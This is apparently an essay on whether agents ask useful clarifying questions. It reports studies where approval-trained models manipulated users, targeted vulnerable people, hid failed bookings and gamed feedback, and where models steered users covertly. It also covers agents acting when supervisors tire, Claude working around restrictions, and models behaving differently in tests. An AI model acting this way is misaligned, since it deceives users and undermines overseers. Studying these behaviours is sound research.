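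The counterfactual method is hard to use outside a grid. Designers have to decide in advance whose answer counts and in what circumstances, and define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. Armstrong and colleagues write that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem because people are often included in the process to correct mistakes nobody foresaw. Armstrong and colleagues suggest seeking compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change.

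The agent also has to estimate what would have happened. On the grid, it can find out by asking the mother. But if the right answer is what someone would have written had the agent never been turned on, nobody can check the estimate, and the agent may confidently act on a bad guess.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by learning a reward function first and optimising it afterwards. A finished reward model is like the envelope from an hour ago, because a chatbot can exploit the model's errors but can't change the model. Training on the approval of the person in the conversation is more like the envelope in an hour's time, because the chatbot's replies affect that approval.

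### Language models that learned to manipulate simulated users

The grid agents are toy examples with 36 possible states. They can predict exactly how each parent's answer will affect their reward, and they follow a learning rule that researchers designed to go wrong. A language model has no such rule written into it, so the theory alone can't show that training one on approval would produce similar behaviour.

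Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) provided early experimental evidence in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, in about 128,000 conversations with different openings. Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Each round of training made the behaviour in the best-rated sixteenth of conversations more likely and the behaviour in the worst-rated sixteenth less likely. The setup imitated a company that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions.

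| Conversation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage drug use, gambling or theft |
| Booking a trip or event | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky activity | A user who tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers, so that more users tried it |
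| Politics | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters. When the trained therapy model wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

The advice conversations come closest to riggable learning, because the model's reply changed what the user did, and the user's experience then changed the later ratings. Whether this counts as rigging depends on what the ratings represent. Williams and colleagues prefer the term "feedback gaming" because their models exploited flaws in how people rate replies and didn't lastingly change what people value, though they add that the mathematics would allow either description.

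The model also learned whom to manipulate. In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background notes suggested that they were gullible. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. In another version, half the users were vulnerable, and the model learned to target them using the only clue available, which was that they liked red and the others liked blue.

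Standard tests were poor at detecting the change. Scores for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often stayed about the same. Adding safety examples to the training data, even as 75% of it, improved the test scores but did little to reduce harmful therapy advice. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but it learned to nudge users away from booking instead, which was harder to detect.

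The conditions were artificial. The booking tool failed every time, users who took bad advice went on to enjoy themselves, and no real person took part. Williams and colleagues tested whether such behaviour could emerge and didn't estimate how common it would be. The models are also small and old by current standards.

### What happened with real users

A commercial product soon showed a milder version of the same problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names a new reward signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, as part of the likely cause. OpenAI had made several changes at once, including to memory, and believes that together they weakened the main reward signal,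 which had limited sycophancy. The incident therefore doesn't show how much the new signal contributed. As in the 2024 experiments, most of the tests before release had looked good, and so had a trial with a small group of users.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test by Meta. Users of its chatbot can react to a message with a heart, and about one message in a thousand gets one. Meta trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, giving this prediction a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

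| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The models learned to end conversations. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye over and over to a user who was typing gibberish.

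Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original. This is evidence that rewarding approval can make a model ask less. But the questions Han and colleagues counted came at the end of replies and included general offers such as "How can I help you further?" The simplest explanation is that users give hearts when a conversation is ending, and such questions prolong it. The model didn't need to foresee an unwelcome answer to learn to ask less, unlike the grid agent that avoided both parents.

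The evidence about paid annotators is more disputed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that ordinary training on human preferences made models better at persuading people that wrong answers were right. Their evaluators had only a few minutes for each answer. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that, in a task of answering questions about a story, it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded convincing.

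Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer model whose context window could hold the whole story. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They repeated only one of the original setups and didn't repeat the tests with people, so they haven't shown that annotator feedback is safe. Carroll also co-led the 2024 experiments on user feedback, and the critique accepts that training on users' approval has led deployed systems to mislead people. Annotator and user feedback may have different effects partly because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it but learns a lot about a user during a conversation.

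### Steering answers and choosing questions

Newer models can also influence people without any sign that they are seeking approval. In *Advising or Convincing?* (November 2026), Pradhan, Fore and colleagues put 220 contested questions to six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. They first made each model pick a side, then started a new conversation in which a user leaned one way and wanted help thinking the question through. The reply criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the user leaned against the model's side, compared with 16% when the user agreed with it. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't disclose that it had a view.

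On public policy, three models mostly followed the user's opinion, two usually gave no verdict, and Grok 4.6 pushed its own view. Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences to training but don't identify which part. Optimizing a model for good ratings would more naturally make it agree with the user, so this steering probably has a different cause from the flattery in GPT-4o. The experiment looked only at steering through advice and didn't examine which questions a model asks.

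Questions can influence people too. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation. Everyone saw one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement, such as a lock that couldn't be installed within the week. Those who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept an error if a question had covered that part of the decision.

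The assistant also used these participants' answers, so its recommendations suited them better, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of being asked. The researchers had picked the questions, so no model was using them to get its work accepted. But if the effect is real, a model rewarded when people accept its work could gain by asking them about the weakest part of it, even if it ignored what they said about everything else.

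Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a related route. People who supervise agents for long periods get tired and approve requests quickly. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. An agent might even learn to act when its supervisor is least likely to inspect its actions, like the agent on Armstrong's earlier list that waits until someone is tired. This is an argument about incentives, which the paper does not test experimentally.

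There is little direct evidence about the questions themselves. In the 2024 booking conversations, the model sometimes responded to a failed booking by asking the user for more information, as if nothing had gone wrong. The question helped the model avoid admitting the error, whatever the user answered. In another test, vulnerable and other users began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. Williams and colleagues counted harmful conversations, so the figures don't show whether the model asked questions to find out which kind of user it was talking to.

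The grid agent's pointless question has a loose parallel in a sample transcript from *Beyond expert users* (2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked a user 20 questions about films. Of these, 14 were about requirements the user had already stated. We can't tell why from a single transcript, and nothing suggests that the model had to hear an answer again before it could act on it.

There is good evidence, mostly from simulated users and partly from real products, that training on approval can teach models to shape people's answers. None of these studies tests whether trained models choose questions, or people to ask, because of the answers they expect, and there seems to be no published experiment that does.

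Researchers could give a language model its own version of the two parents. An agent that needs permission to spend money could write to either of two managers, and old messages would show that one usually approves such requests and the other usually refuses. Both managers should reply equally fast so that convenience doesn't affect the choice, as it did when the grid agent went to the father only because he was nearer. If the agent wrote to the lenient manager more often after being rewarded for approvals, even about purchases that the company's rules assign to the strict one, it would be acting like the child. Comparing it with a second agent, rewarded according to the strict manager's decision whichever manager it asked, would show whether the reward caused the behavior.

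## Claude Code: how often a deployed agent stops to ask

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A developer gives it a goal, and it reads and edits files, runs programs and reports back. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how often the agent stopped to ask its users something and how often they interrupted it. Most of the experiments described so far used a simulated user who always answered, whereas the users in this study were people with their own work to finish, who could stop the agent at any time.

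### Counting questions and interruptions

The study divides each session into turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from less than 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

Anthropic used about 500,000 interactive sessions to compare how often Claude Code asked for clarification with how often users interrupted it, at each level of goal complexity. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions, so Claude estimated how complex each user's goal was and identified the clarification requests and interruptions.

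With this many sessions, the margin of sampling error is below 0.9%, but it doesn't account for labelling mistakes. Anthropic checked by hand a related label for whether a person was involved in an agent's action. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. If Claude made similar mistakes when counting questions, a larger sample wouldn't correct them.

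### What "more than twice as often" compares

Accounts of the study agree that Claude asks for clarification about twice as often on the most complex tasks, but they differ on the baseline. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI agents, compares Claude's questions with human interruptions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* and a TechRadar report compare hard tasks with easy ones.

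In its summary of findings, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints, Anthropic says that Claude stops to ask more than twice as often as people interrupt it on the most complex tasks. In the main text, Anthropic says that Claude stops to ask more than twice as often on those tasks as on tasks of minimal complexity.

Cosmic also reports that on the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, so Claude asked 2.3 times as often as users interrupted. If it is also correct that Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, then it asked in fewer than 8.2% of turns on the simplest tasks.

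Anthropic suggests that the increase shows "some calibration" in Claude's judgement of its own uncertainty. Longer turns probably don't fully explain it. Complex tasks keep Claude working longer in each turn, which gives it more chances to run into a problem, but this also gives the user more chances to interrupt, and questions increased faster than interruptions did. The result differs from the tests of REVOIR's competitors, where models asked less when they reasoned for longer, though a harder task isn't the same as more reasoning effort.

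### Why Claude stops and why people interrupt

Anthropic also looked at the reasons, using 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. Claude described each stop and grouped similar reasons together, and the researchers merged some of the groups. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
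| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only some of these stops are about what the user wants. In 48% of stops, Claude offers a choice or clarifies a vague request. In another 33%, it asks for test results or access, which it would need even if it understood the user's wishes perfectly.

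A choice between approaches is much like the robot's choice between movements. Suppose a developer wants to store customer records, and Claude offers one design that runs faster and another that is easier to maintain. The developer's answer is informative unless the two designs are practically the same, in which case this is another coin-toss question. The 35% figure doesn't distinguish informative questions from coin-toss ones.

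Users most often interrupt to supply missing context or a correction, and in many of these cases Claude may have needed to ask a question first. Anthropic reports the reasons only for all tasks combined. If the same proportions held for the most complex goals, Claude would stop to clarify a vague request about as often as users would interrupt to supply context or a correction. Each would happen in about 2% of turns (13% of 16.4% and 32% of 7.1%, respectively). This estimate is rough, and a question wouldn't have prevented every correction.

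### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

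Experienced users therefore rely more on corrections, which REVOIR weighs against questions. Corrections work fairly well in programming because a developer can run the code and see whether it does what they wanted. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. Corrections could therefore replace fewer questions in those fields.

People can intervene less often without the work getting worse. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. However, Claude itself judged which tasks succeeded, and the figures don't show whether better questions contributed.

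Anthropic separately examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and both figures are upper limits because Claude's estimates of human involvement tended to be too high. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. That is about 8,000 actions, and asking first matters most for these. The 0.8% figure doesn't show how many of them a person had approved.

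### Useful questions and missing ones

Suppose two agents each take on 100 complex tasks, 16 of which depend on something only the user knows. One agent asks about exactly those 16. The other asks about 16 tasks chosen at random, so only two or three of its questions are likely to be needed. Both agents ask on 16% of tasks, almost the same rate as Claude on its most complex goals.

Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. One such feature is Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before changing any files. Even when Claude is right to stop, another question might have been more useful than the one it asked.

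Questions that Claude never asked are even harder to study. If Claude guesses what a vague request means, the session looks the same as one with a clear request, unless the user notices a wrong guess and says so. Some users will accept the wrong result, and others will fix it themselves later. A low rate of interruptions could therefore mean that Claude understood people well or that they missed its errors.

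A developer could check whether an agent's questions are needed by having it record its best guess before asking each one. If the user's answer nearly always matched the guess, most of the questions would be unnecessary. To find questions it should have asked but didn't, the agent could occasionally ask when it would otherwise have gone ahead, much as Plaut and colleagues' agent asks its mentor at random moments. If those answers often differed from its guesses, the agent was relying on guesses too often. Users would have to answer some extra questions, but a small random sample might be enough.

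Benchmarks avoid the problem by specifying the missing information in advance. *ClarifyCodeBench and the Clarification Gap* (2026) describes a test by Fang and colleagues that gives six leading models 419 ambiguous programming tasks. People labelled the ambiguities in each task and wrote the questions that would resolve them, along with the answers. A model scores well by asking those questions without wasting turns, so the test can detect a question that the model should have asked but didn't. The results also show that models that write code well aren't necessarily good at finding out what the code should do.

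### Later usage data

The February study covers late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic has released several new models since. In a later study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and found that Claude was handling more complex and valuable tasks. If Claude still asks more on complex tasks, this change alone would have made it ask more often overall.

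*Anthropic's Report on Claude Code Highlights Human-AI Collaboration in Coding* (Miller, 2026) reports that users in that study made about 70% of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about carrying out the work. This fits the earlier finding that Claude most often stops to offer a choice of approaches. But Claude made roughly 30% of the planning decisions. Users may have had preferences about some of these, and the percentages don't show when Claude should have checked first.

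Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code data from outside Anthropic, found that most sessions were very short but the longest-running 0.1% of agents worked for more than an hour. The longer an agent works alone, the more work the user may have to redo if it misunderstood the request. None of these later figures measures how often Claude asks, so the February study still seems to be the best public evidence on that.

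### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same. It also recommends training models to recognise their own uncertainty and raise problems unprompted, although an agent that gains from acting alone may have a reason to overstate its confidence. But Anthropic opposes rules requiring people to approve every action, because it expects them to cause friction without necessarily improving safety. It would rather ensure that people can monitor an agent and intervene when it matters.

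Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* likens an agent to a virtual collaborator that can handle a complex project from start to finish while the user does other things. An agent asked to help plan a wedding might research venues, compare prices and draw up a budget by itself. The agent can't depend on the user to catch a misunderstanding early, because the user isn't watching.

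OpenAI's guidance gives more attention to working out what people want from context. On 29 October 2026, the company revised its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand people's preferences. The Spec also requires models to be truthful about their uncertainty. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that models must now cooperate with people who monitor, correct or stop them.

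Context can make a question unnecessary. In the earlier example of two March reports, an assistant that remembered sending this client the sales report every month could reasonably send it again. But the memory might be out of date, and the user may not know that the assistant relied on it. Anthropic advises asking about ambiguous tasks, but almost every request is somewhat ambiguous, so the model still has to judge whether a question is worth the interruption.

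Examples could help a model learn where to draw that line. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the revised document solid but criticises many of its new examples because several considerations in them point to the same answer. Such examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A useful example for clarifying questions would be one where there are good reasons both to ask and to act without asking.

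Good guidance also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes some cases where Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Agents may also behave differently in tests and in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Naming the wrong objective moved performance substantially in the opposite direction.

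The same problem could affect tests of clarifying questions, which Hsu and Arnesen didn't study. If a model treats a coding benchmark as a test of whether it can finish without help, it may guess what an ambiguous request means, even if it would have asked a real user.
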